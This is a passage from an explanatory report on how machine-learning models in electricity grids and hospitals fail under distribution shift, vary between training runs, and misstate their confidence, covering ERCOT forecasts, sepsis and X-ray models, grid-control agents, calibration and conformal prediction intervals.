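| Battery energy | 6.2% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Large flexible loads | 6.6% | 4.8% | 16.0% |

In the evening the large-load forecast was off by an average of 449 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. ERCOT's percentages may understate the error. Dividing its errors in megawatts by its percentages gives about 2,800 megawatts for every period, so the percentages seem to use a fixed base instead of actual consumption. If these customers used only 1,500 megawatts one evening, an error of 449 megawatts would be 30 percent of their consumption.

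ERCOT doesn't explain the evening errors. A likely reason is that these customers use less electricity when it is expensive, which often happens early in the evening as solar power fades. A small change in price can then lead them to cut hundreds of megawatts of demand. The battery tool uses the same methods and the same ten days of data, yet it does better in the evening than at other times, so the errors probably occur because these customers are hard to predict.

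New data centres are also difficult to forecast because they have no past consumption to learn from. Suppose one is still installing machines and uses 20 megawatts more each day. Its consumption tomorrow will be higher than on any of the past ten days. Most of ERCOT's methods are tree ensembles, which mostly combine outcomes from the training data and so are poor at predicting levels above the range of that data. Their forecasts would be too low every day until the data centre stopped growing. The developer's installation schedule would improve the forecasts more than another week of data.

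Evening errors of 449 megawatts are small compared with the 74,100 megawatts Texas used at its peak during Winter Storm Elliott. They will matter more if large customers' share of demand grows.

### Sepsis alerts and chest X-rays

Hospitals provide stronger evidence of what happens when a model moves to a new site. Epic, whose patient record software is common in US hospitals, supplied a sepsis alert program with a reported AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the program missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18 percent of all hospital stays.

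Differences between the patients explain only part of the gap, because Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. The program was a form of logistic regression, which is a fairly simple kind of model.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the program looked much better when they included predictions made late in a patient's stay. Before doctors had ordered a blood culture, it did little better than chance. It had apparently learned to recognise patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

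The health news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised its definition of sepsis and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures therefore describe an old version. The advice implies that a good result at one hospital isn't enough to justify using the model at another.

A study of chest X-rays shows more clearly how such a failure arises. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on images from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third.

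The network could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, using details such as the markers that technicians place beside the patient. About 34 percent of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent at the other. Rating images by hospital alone, with those from the first hospital as riskier, gave an AUC of 0.861. This shortcut works in a random split because the test images come from the same two hospitals, but it fails on images from a third hospital.

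### Harder tests

Developers can improve on a random split by holding back a whole period or site for testing. In a walk-forward test, they train a forecasting model on data up to a certain date, test it on the following days, then move the date forward and repeat. For a screening model, they can hold back entire network layouts. These tests take little effort, so developers have little excuse for skipping them. But the tests can reveal only the shifts that are in the records, as the French forecasters found in March 2020.

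Developers can also test models on simulated conditions that haven't occurred. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) argues for making such tests a normal part of evaluating forecasts. They work best for power flow, because engineers can use physics to calculate the correct result for an outage that has never happened. Nobody knows how much electricity a city would use at an unprecedented 45°C, so a simulated heatwave only tests whether the model's forecast matches the simulation's assumptions.

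Synthetic training data has to vary in the right ways. Li and colleagues trained neural networks for optimal power flow on different sets of data. In one set, all the loads rose and fell together; many researchers generate data this way for convenience. On realistic test cases, networks trained on that set broke the grid's limits more than networks trained on the other data. The networks did best when every load in the training data varied independently. Real demand doesn't behave this way, but independent variation exposes the network to more combinations of loads.

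### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitoring program can compare each new input with the training data and warn the operator if it looks unfamiliar. The simplest check is whether each value lies within its past range. That misses strange combinations. Suppose demand in two neighbouring suburbs usually rises and falls together, with a correlation r of 0.9. If z₁ and z₂ are the two demands, measured in standard deviations from their averages, a common measure of unfamiliarity called the Mahalanobis distance is

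d = √[ (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²) ]

On a hot evening, both suburbs might be 2 standard deviations above average, which gives a distance of about 2.1. If one suburb is 2 above and the other is 2 below, the distance is about 8.9, even though each value alone is just as common. A program that checks each suburb's range separately would treat the two evenings alike.

Unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to wrong answers, and operators would learn to ignore warnings that came too often. On the grid that Li and colleagues studied, an alarm triggered whenever a line changed status would go off about six times an hour. Checking for unfamiliar inputs also can't detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. For example, a mild Tuesday in lockdown has the same temperature and day of the week as any other mild Tuesday, but people use electricity differently.

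A warning is useful only if the operator has something better to fall back on. For power flow, the operator can use the conventional solver. For demand, there may be nothing much better, as ERCOT found when its backup models' forecasts were also too low. The operator can still keep more power stations ready, which costs money but doesn't require an accurate forecast.

### Retraining

When the relationship between a model's inputs and electricity demand changes, the model needs new data, and its designers must decide how quickly it should adjust. Suppose it forecasts 60,000 megawatts and actual demand is 54,000. Correcting a tenth of each error would lower the next forecast by 600 megawatts, and correcting half would lower it by 3,000. Faster correction helps the model recover sooner from a change like a lockdown, but in normal times it shifts the forecast too far after an unusual day.

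Obst and colleagues kept the French model's curves but used a Kalman filter, a standard method for deciding how large each correction should be, to strengthen or weaken each curve as new data arrived. This reduced the error in the first month of lockdown from 4.83 to 3.66 percent. The error fell to 2.73 percent when they also set the filter to make much larger corrections from 16 March, the date of the break, which a person had to supply. In the following weeks it was 1.62 percent, close to normal.

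They also used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. Applying the changes in Italian demand to the French model reduced its typical error on the first two days from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts, before any French lockdown data existed. Later, Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and the Italian corrections made the forecasts less accurate than they would have been without them. The best results in the first month came from combining 12 forecasts and continually giving more weight to those that had been performing well. One of the 12 treated every day as a Saturday, and although it was inaccurate on its own, it offset the others' tendency to overestimate demand.

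Retraining can also keep a temporary change in a model's forecasts for too long. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes a model that learned the low demand of spring 2020 and reproduced it in much of its forecast for the following year. Adding the lockdown dates as an input helped, but the sudden change in demand remained hard to model even in hindsight.

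Forecasters can retrain on actual demand, but developers of a screening model have to calculate the right answers by running power flow on the new layout. They can hardly do that and retrain every ten minutes, so it makes more sense to train on many layouts in advance and send any case that is too different from all of them to the conventional solver.

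## How much do small changes in training or input data alter the result?

Training uses random numbers, so retraining a model on the same data usually produces a slightly different model. The old and new versions may have equal test scores and still give different answers for a particular patient or power line. A small change in a trained model's inputs, such as an error from a faulty sensor, can also change its answer.

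### Where chance enters training

Developers usually start a neural network's weights at small random numbers. Training then adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, and the batches come in random order. Early adjustments influence later ones, so a different start or a different order leads to different final weights. The computer generates both the starting weights and the order from a single number, the random seed, so changing the seed is enough to produce a different version of the model.

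Chance also affects the data, since a hospital could easily have admitted somewhat different patients last year. Developers also tune settings such as the size of each adjustment, typically by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-back examples. If several score almost the same, the choice between them is largely luck. In reinforcement learning, the program also tries some actions at random, which affects the situations it learns from.

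Two models with the same accuracy can disagree on many individual cases. If each gets 90 of 100 cases right, they may make the same ten mistakes, or they may make entirely different ones and disagree on 20 cases. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image recognition networks that differed only in their random seed. Each got about 75.9 percent of the test images right, but on average any two gave different answers for 16 percent of the images.

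### Many ways to fit the same data

Underspecification occurs when many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Other researchers had already studied such sets of models, but D'Amour and colleagues argued that underspecification is a major reason models fail in use.

Suppose that on every evening in a utility's records, line B carried exactly two thirds as much power as line A. Engineers train a simple model to predict the flow on A after the loss of B. Half of B's power shifts to A, so the right formula is A + ½B. But any formula of the form aA + bB fits the records perfectly if a + ⅔b = 1⅓, and the one that training finds can depend on the starting numbers. Here are three of them, with flows in megawatts:

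| Formula | Usual evening (A = 840, B = 560) | Unusual evening (A = 840, B = 700) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A + ½B | 1,120 | 1,190 |
| 1⅓A | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| 2B | 1,120 | 1,400 |

On the unusual evening, losing B would push line A past its emergency limit of 1,150 megawatts. The second formula doesn't predict this overload, and the third greatly overestimates it. More records from usual evenings wouldn't help, because all three formulas fit those perfectly.

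Underspecification makes distribution shift harder to prepare for. If a model's training data contain no extreme heat, some versions of the model may perform well in those conditions and others badly. When D'Amour and colleagues tested their 50 networks on heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images. A network's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

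They found the same problem in a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients. Such records reflect hospital routine as well as illness, since most patients have blood tests in the morning and those who need closer monitoring have extra tests at other times. The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using five random seeds for each of three designs, and all had similar scores. They then shifted the times in the records used to evaluate the models and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and differed more between versions. The changes also reversed some decisions, but when two versions differed only in their seed, the reversals were mostly for different patients or at different times.

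A version of the model trained without the time of day scored just as well on the ordinary test, so developers could remove that dependence without losing accuracy. But they would first have to know about the dependence, which the ordinary test didn't show.

### One patient, 100 models

In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) measured how much retraining changes the prediction for a single patient. They trained each type of model 100 times and applied every version to the same 10,000 test patients. In one experiment they used simulated patients, whose true risk they knew. All the models were right about 72 to 74 percent of the time.

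For each patient, they took the 100 predicted risks and measured the width of the range containing the middle 95 percent. The table gives the average width, in percentage points, for patients whose true risk was between 40 and 50 percent:

| Model | 500 training patients, new sample each time | 500 training patients, only the seed changes | 5,000 training patients, new sample each time | 5,000 training patients, only the seed changes |
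| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, exact method | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random batches | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Neural network, 281 parameters | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Neural network, 33,841 parameters | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

When trained on 500 patients, the larger network could give the same person a risk of 20 percent or nearly 70 percent, depending on which patients were in the training sample. Miller and Blume conclude that changing the random seed can matter about as much as changing the training sample. That is reasonable for the networks trained on 5,000 patients, but with 500, changing the sample mattered more than three times as much as changing the seed.

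The training method can also cause variation, even in a simple model. The logistic regression here has only six parameters, and an exact method finds the same best values every time. When the researchers trained it on random batches instead, it varied with the seed, and with 5,000 patients it varied slightly more than either network.

Whether a changed prediction matters depends on the decision. Suppose a hospital gives heart attack patients an extra treatment if their predicted risk of dying within 30 days is at least 7 percent. It trains a network five times on the same data, changing only the seed, and gets these risks for two invented patients:

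| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient 1 | 5.8% | 7.3% | 6.4% | 8.1% | 6.9% |
| Patient 2 | 31% | 22% | 38% | 25% | 34% |

Patient 1's predictions differ by at most 2.3 points, but the patient gets the treatment only with seeds 2 and 4. Patient 2's predictions differ by up to 16 points, and the patient gets the treatment with every seed.

Miller and Blume measure this with a flip rate, the share of model pairs that lead to different decisions. Five models form ten pairs. For patient 1, two models lead to treatment and three don't. Pairing each of the two with each of the three gives six pairs with different decisions, so the flip rate is 60 percent. For patient 2 it is zero. With 100 models the flip rate can't go much above 50 percent, which is what tossing a coin for each decision would give.

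In the simulation, the treatment threshold was a risk of about 53 percent. For patients with a true risk of 40 to 50 percent, the larger network trained on 500 patients had a flip rate of 40 percent when the training sample changed and 6 percent when only the random seed changed. For patients with a true risk below 20 percent, the flip rate was practically zero in both cases.

The researchers also used data from GUSTO-I, a real trial of heart attack treatments in which 7 percent of patients died within 30 days. The networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression. But the threshold was also about 7 percent, and much of the variation was in predictions for patients whose risk was far above it, like patient 2.

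Flips mostly affect borderline patients. If the hospital has chosen its threshold well, the benefits and harms of treatment should be roughly equal for these patients, so a flip usually does little medical harm. A patient could still reasonably object to having their treatment depend on a random number.

### Agents that run a simulated grid

The French transmission operator RTE designed Grid2Op, a simulator in which a program, called an agent, runs a grid in five-minute steps. The agent can switch lines, change how equipment connects within a substation or adjust generation. Some versions include unexpected line failures. The simulation ends early if the grid can't meet demand or breaks into separate parts.

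Grid2Op underlies "Learning to run a power network", a series of competitions held between 2019 and 2023. The first used a grid with 14 substations, and later ones used larger grids. One competition in 2020 attracted over 300 participants, according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*. Successful entries typically combined reinforcement learning with expert rules and simulated each action before taking it, as de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*.

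In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) turned the simulator into a standard test and trained each type of agent five times. On the 14-substation grid, agents using PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, kept the grid running for an average of 74 percent of a month. Adding a rule to do nothing while every line was below 95 percent of capacity raised that to 99 percent. On the larger grids, no method averaged more than 29 percent, even with the shortest list of possible switching actions. Training stopped after 48 hours, so some agents might have improved with more time.

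An average of 74 percent across five agents can come from very different results. Each agent might last for about 74 percent of the month, or four might last for 90 percent and one for 10 percent. The difference matters because a utility would install only one of them.

Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control*, report the variation as well. They also used the 14-substation grid and compared ways of describing the network to a PPO agent, with five seeds for each. Four of the 11 designs did as follows:

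| What the agent receives | Average share of test scenarios completed | Standard deviation between seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Map of the substations | 96.7% | 1.9 points |
| Grid2Op's standard map | 96.2% | 1.2 points |
| Plain list of measurements | 92.9% | 6.4 points |
| Map of every piece of equipment | 86.7% | 4.2 points |

The substation map scored 3.8 points higher than the plain list on average. With only five runs of each, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in consistency is more striking, although five runs don't measure that very precisely either. Two of another design's five runs failed because of numerical errors, so its average of 95.2 percent covers only the three that worked.

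Agents that look several moves ahead seem to do better. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested a search method inspired by the game-playing program AlphaZero on the same small grid. The best agent using this method survived 98.4 percent of the time steps, compared with 91.8 percent for a strong version of PPO, and its results varied much less between scenarios. But it needed about 40 million training steps, compared with 100,000 for PPO. Both percentages are averages of the best point in each of four training runs, so they don't show how often an agent got worse later in training.

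Seeds also matter in medical uses of reinforcement learning. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) describes a program that chooses doses in early drug trials. Depending on the seed, the program picked the correct dose about 54 to 58 percent of the time, a wider range than the choice of test cases would explain.

### Faulty readings

The effect of an input error depends on how the model uses the input. If a forecasting formula adds 60 megawatts per degree, a thermometer that reads one degree too high makes the forecast 60 megawatts too high. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action can react more abruptly. If opening a breaker scores 0.41 and doing nothing scores 0.40, a tiny error in one reading can reverse the choice.

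Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a trained agent on the 14-substation grid. They altered the measurements the agent received but not the grid itself. At each step, there was a fixed chance of a new fault, which either set one reading to zero or multiplied it by a random factor. Faults lasted half an hour on average, so with a 20 percent chance of a new fault every five minutes, about 1.2 readings would be wrong at any time.

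At that fault rate, the agent kept the grid running for about 95 percent as long as it did with correct data. It chose a different action in about 6 of every 1,000 steps, or roughly 49 times in a month. When a new fault occurred at every step, it chose a different action in 34 of every 1,000. The new actions had almost nothing in common with the original ones. The agent also acted more often for the same result, and on a real grid unnecessary switching wears out equipment. Deliberate tampering could do far more harm than random faults, cutting how long the grid ran and the other main performance measures to less than 30 percent of normal.

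Performance recovered slowly. At the 20 percent fault rate, it took an average of about 44 simulated hours to climb from its lowest point after a drop to its next high point. New faults kept arriving during that time, and a wrong switching action can have effects that outlast the fault that caused it, because it changes the grid itself.

These results come from one agent on a very small grid. The test also left out state estimation, which in a control room would correct some bad readings before they reached the agent.

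### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to train a model several times and report the spread. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a newer set of power system tests, uses five seeds for each task and gives confidence intervals. Five runs can reveal large variation but may miss rare failures. If all five go well, the true share of bad runs could still be as high as 45 percent (because 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). More runs need more computing, which Miller and Blume note may be a burden for large models.

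Developers can also make agents more consistent by training them in harder conditions. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) found that simulating line failures during training reduced the variation between runs but also lowered the agents' rewards.

Averaging the predictions of several models cancels out some of the randomness. If the models vary independently, averaging ten of them divides the spread by √10, or about 3.2, so the 13.7-point spread from changing the seed would fall to about 4.3 points. Averaging would do little about the spread that comes from having only 500 patients, because all ten models would learn from the same patients. It also takes more computation, so a network that is 100 times faster than a power flow simulator would be only ten times faster if a utility ran ten copies one after another.

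D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging may not help in unfamiliar conditions, because the average includes models that fail there. It may be better to test each model in those conditions and choose one that does well. Averaging also doesn't work for switching actions, since a breaker is either open or closed, so the models would have to vote instead.

Another option is to keep one version of the model fixed, so that patient 1 gets the same decision on Monday and Tuesday. This makes the decision consistent but no less arbitrary, and the model gradually goes out of date. Fixing the version would be a poor choice for the two ERCOT tools that retrain every day on the past ten days of data.

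When a utility replaces a model, it can run regression tests, which compare the old and new versions on a saved set of cases. Suppose each version of a screening model flags 200 of 10,000 saved outages as dangerous, but the new version drops 12 that the old one flagged and adds 12 others. The totals are identical, so only a case-by-case comparison reveals the change. Engineers can then run the full power flow calculation on those 24 outages to find out which version is right. The main burden is staff time, because someone has to update the saved cases as the grid changes.

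Engineers should compare two versions of an agent by the results of their actions in a simulator as well as by the actions themselves, because the two may open different breakers and both relieve the overload. Similarly, a 12-megawatt change in a 3,100-megawatt demand forecast will rarely affect which power stations an operator starts.

A utility can use the spread between versions to decide which cases need more checking. Suppose ten versions of a screening model predict that line A would carry between 1,090 and 1,110 megawatts after an outage. If the line's limit is 1,150 megawatts, the differences don't affect the decision. If the predictions range from 1,140 to 1,160, the utility should send the case to the full power flow calculation. This check doesn't catch errors that all the versions share, and ten versions trained on the same unrepresentative evenings may all make the same error.

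## Does the model know when it is likely to be wrong?

Many models give a confidence with each answer, such as 95 percent that an outage is dangerous. Operators could use these numbers to decide which answers to check. This would take much less computing than comparing ten versions of the model, but it only works if the numbers roughly match how often the model is right.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a screening model raises 100 alarms, each with 95 percent confidence, and the full power flow calculation confirms 80 of them. The model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A single false alarm would not show overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong about roughly five of the 100.

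A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. If a hospital halved every risk its sepsis program predicted, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUC wouldn't change. The AUC of 0.63 that Wong and colleagues found in Michigan therefore doesn't show whether a predicted risk of 20 percent means that one patient in five has sepsis.

### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Developers sort predictions into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions:

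ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, and n is the total.

Suppose the same screening model also clears 9,900 outages with 99 percent confidence, and 99 percent of them really are safe. Confidence matches accuracy in that bin, so the ECE is 100/10,000 × 15, or 0.15 points. The model looks almost perfect, although a fifth of its alarms are false. It has also cleared 99 dangerous outages, more than the 80 it caught. These misses don't raise the ECE, because 99 percent confidence implies a 1 percent error rate.

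For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests looking at the largest gap in any bin, which is 15 points here. But errors can also cancel out within a bin. A model with 90 percent confidence might be right 98 percent of the time on mild evenings and 58 percent on hot ones. If one evening in five is hot, it is right 90 percent of the time overall, and the bin shows no gap. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that binning tends to make ECE understate the true error.

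### Why training can inflate confidence

Training usually penalises a network by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the network already had the answer right. A large network can eventually get nearly all its training examples right, and after that it can reduce the penalty only by becoming more confident. It is then similarly confident on new examples, even though it gets more of them wrong.

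Guo and colleagues saw signs of this in a 110-layer image network. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent, but its average penalty on the same images got worse. Developers who cared only about accuracy would have kept training. The highest ECE in the study was 16.5 points, compared with 4.9 for an older five-layer design on the same images. Deeper and wider networks were generally more overconfident, though the researchers didn't claim to have proved the cause. *h-calibration* (2025) reports that later studies also link overconfidence to overfitting, or learning the training examples too closely.

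### Correcting the confidence

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's confidence without retraining it. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the network's internal scores by a single number, T, before converting them to probabilities. With two possible answers, a probability p corresponds to a score of ln(p / (1 − p)), so 95 percent corresponds to 2.94 and 80 percent to 1.39. Setting T to 2.94/1.39, or about 2.1, would lower the confidence on the 100 alarms from 95 to 80 percent. Accuracy doesn't change, because the most likely answer stays the same.

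Developers choose T using held-out examples. On the worst network in Guo and colleagues' study, this reduced the ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3. But a single T can't correct every kind of error. In the screening example, a T of 2.1 would also lower the confidence for cleared outages from a correct 99 percent to about 90. The developers would need separate corrections for alarms and clearances.

Guo and colleagues concluded that networks had become less well calibrated as they became more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found better calibration in some newer designs. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then found that a still later generation was underconfident. One of these networks, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2 percent of images correctly but had an ECE of 9.4 points, mostly because its confidence was too low. An older and less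 accurate network had an ECE of 3.8 points. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6 points and the older network's to 2.1.

Underconfidence usually leads only to some unnecessary checking, and it can provide a safety margin. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images, accuracy fell faster than confidence. The older networks became even more overconfident, while the newer ones became better calibrated because they had started out underconfident. Recalibrating on ordinary images removed that margin. On the most heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling left one of the newer networks with an ECE 3.4 points higher than without recalibration.

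Results from everyday photographs may not apply to hospitals. Hekler and colleagues also tested four medical datasets, including X-rays and ultrasound, each with about 800 to 110,000 images. On these, convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small local patterns, were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. *MUSE* (2026) describes a new network for interpreting radio signals that was still overconfident on all four of its datasets, although temperature scaling cut its ECE by 45 to 70 percent. A hospital or utility therefore has to measure a model's calibration on its own data rather than infer it from the model's age or accuracy.

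### Forecast intervals and reserves

A probabilistic forecast gives a range of outcomes instead of a single number, often using quantiles, which are levels the outcome should stay below a stated share of the time. The 5 and 95 percent quantiles bound a 90 percent interval. Forecasters check such intervals by calculating their coverage, the share of hours in which the actual value fell inside. A 90 percent interval is calibrated if its coverage is about 90 percent.

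Operators can use an interval to set reserves, the spare capacity they keep ready in case the forecast is wrong. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (2026) explains how the interval's two ends become reserve requirements. If the forecast is 3,100 megawatts and the interval runs from 2,800 to 3,400, the operator keeps enough reserve to raise or lower generation by 300 megawatts. If the interval should have reached 3,550, demand will exceed what the reserve can cover more than one evening in 20, and the operator will have to find the missing power at short notice. If the interval is too wide, the operator wastes money on idle generators.

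Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift*, measured this problem using ERCOT's records. They trained a tree ensemble to predict how far net load, which is demand minus wind and solar generation, would differ from the day-ahead forecast. Its 90 percent intervals covered only 85.8 percent of hours in 2024 and 2025, even though they retrained it every month. Almost all the excess misses were in the more dangerous direction, with net load above the interval in 9.3 percent of hours instead of 5, or about 1,630 hours over the two years instead of 880.

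An imperfect interval can still be better than the method it replaces. *Dynamic Reserve Setting* (Evans, Kalair and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for Britain's grid operator, designed to set enough reserve for all but about 0.3 percent of half-hours. The model's reserve fell short in 0.43 percent, compared with 2.66 percent for the operator's existing method, and its average shortfall was 397 megawatts instead of 774. The comparison probably overstates the model's advantage, because the two methods used different definitions of the error they had to cover and the researchers picked the test days at random from the same years as the training days. The operator later built a dashboard that shows the model's output to control engineers, according to NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting*.

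### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, a utility can turn a model's past errors into a 90 percent interval for tonight's demand in four steps:

1. Collect 99 past forecasts for evenings that weren't in the training data, and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest, which might be 420 megawatts.
4. Add 420 megawatts to tonight's forecast and subtract 420 from it to get the two ends of the interval.

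This works because tonight's error, once added to the list, is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th, provided tonight is like the other evenings. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case it is no more than 420 megawatts.

With n past errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the utility takes the kth smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

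Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds however bad the model is. A bad model has larger past errors, so it gets a wider interval.

The guarantee is an average over all evenings. If one evening in ten is hot, the intervals could cover 95 percent of mild evenings and only 45 percent of hot ones and still reach 90 percent overall. The utility can calibrate hot evenings separately, but it needs enough past errors from them, at least 999 for a 99.9 percent interval. With fewer, the interval becomes infinite because the formula requires an error beyond the largest on record. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a version with finite intervals at such levels, although any such method has to extrapolate from the errors on record.

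Another drawback of the basic method is that it adds the same 420 megawatts on calm and stormy evenings. Conformalized quantile regression avoids this by starting with a model's own lower and upper quantiles, which can be further apart in a storm. It measures how far earlier outcomes fell outside those quantiles and moves both quantiles outwards by the amount needed to reach the target. If the original intervals were too wide, it moves them inwards.

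### When a heat wave arrives

All of this relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the errors would be just as likely in any other order. A heat wave breaks this assumption because its errors cluster in time and tend to be larger than those on the 99 earlier evenings. Tonight's error is then much more likely to be near the top of the list than near the bottom.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced a method that adjusts the intervals as outcomes arrive. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) explain a simple version in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*. The margin on each side of the forecast grows by η(1 − α) after a miss and shrinks by ηα after a hit, where η is the step size and α is the target miss rate. If η is 100 megawatts and the target is 90 percent coverage, each miss adds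 90 megawatts and each hit removes 10. The margin stays level in the long run only if there are nine hits for every miss.

Suppose a five-day heat wave produces the following errors, and the utility learns each one before it makes the next forecast:

| Day | Error | Fixed margin | Adaptive margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 380 MW | 420 MW, hit | 420 MW, hit |
| 2 | 510 MW | 420 MW, miss | 410 MW, miss |
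| 3 | 640 MW | 420 MW, miss | 500 MW, miss |
| 4 | 700 MW | 420 MW, miss | 590 MW, miss |
| 5 | 590 MW | 420 MW, miss | 680 MW, hit |

The adaptive margin does better, but it still misses on three of the five days. After the fifth day it is 670 megawatts, and it needs 25 hits in a row to return to 420.

Adding up the changes over T days shows what the method guarantees:

share of misses = α + (final margin − starting margin) / (ηT)

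For the heat wave, this is 0.1 + 250/500 = 0.6, or three days in five. Over a whole year, the same 250-megawatt rise would add only 0.7 percentage points to the 10 percent target. So the long-run share of misses approaches the target whatever the weather, as long as the margin stays within some limit. But the misses can still cluster in the week when the grid is under the most strain. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes the guarantee as weaker than the standard one.

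### Coverage in practice

Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction*, tested day-ahead solar forecasts from a US national laboratory for ERCOT and two grids in the central states, MISO and SPP. They corrected the intervals with a conformal method that gives more weight to past errors from similar conditions, such as the same time of day. The table shows the coverage of 90 percent intervals during daylight hours in 2019:

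| Grid | Whole grid, original | Whole grid, corrected | Single sites, original | Single sites, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERCOT | 77.5% | 90.1% | 47.9% | 89.8% |
| MISO | 82.1% | 91.9% | 71.2% | 90.4% |
| SPP | 80.9% | 90.7% | 58.8% | 90.4% |

At individual sites in Texas, the original intervals contained the actual value less than half the time. Correcting them more than doubled their average width, from 21 to 46 percent of a site's capacity. For MISO as a whole, the corrected intervals were 29 percent narrower than the originals yet contained the actual value in more hours, presumably because the originals had been wide at the wrong times.

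Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues compared several corrections for their ERCOT reserves. The outcome of one day could affect reserves only two days later, because operators have to submit the next day's requirements before the current day is over. In this table, the target for each type of miss is 5 percent:

| Method | Too little upward reserve | Too little downward reserve | Average total reserve |
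| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 9.3% | 5.0% | 7,535 MW |
| Conformal, using the latest 100 days | about 6.4% | about 3.3% | 8,520 MW |
| Adaptive, each direction separately | 4.9% | 4.6% | 8,571 MW |

The 100-day method reached its overall coverage target of 90 percent but left too little upward reserve, offset by more downward reserve than necessary. Correcting each direction separately fixed this with only 51 megawatts more reserve. Compared with no correction, better coverage required about 1,000 megawatts of extra reserve on average. The study didn't model power station failures or check whether the lines could carry the reserve to where it was needed, so the results don't prove that the grid would have been secure.

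A miss of 10 megawatts also lowers coverage as much as a miss of 3,000. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues therefore tested a second method that limits the average reserve shortfall. It brought the shortfalls close to their limits in both directions and used 5.3 percent less reserve than an uncorrected model designed for the same limits.

A method can achieve good coverage by making its intervals very wide. In a test on electricity demand in New South Wales, *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) reports that one adaptive method covered 93.9 percent of outcomes but had an infinite average width, so at least one of its intervals was unbounded. Researchers therefore report width alongside coverage or combine the two in the Winkler score. The score is the interval's width plus, when the outcome falls outside the interval, a penalty of 2/α times the distance outside,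 where α is the intended miss rate. For a 90 percent interval, α is 0.1, so each megawatt outside adds as much to the score as 20 megawatts of width.

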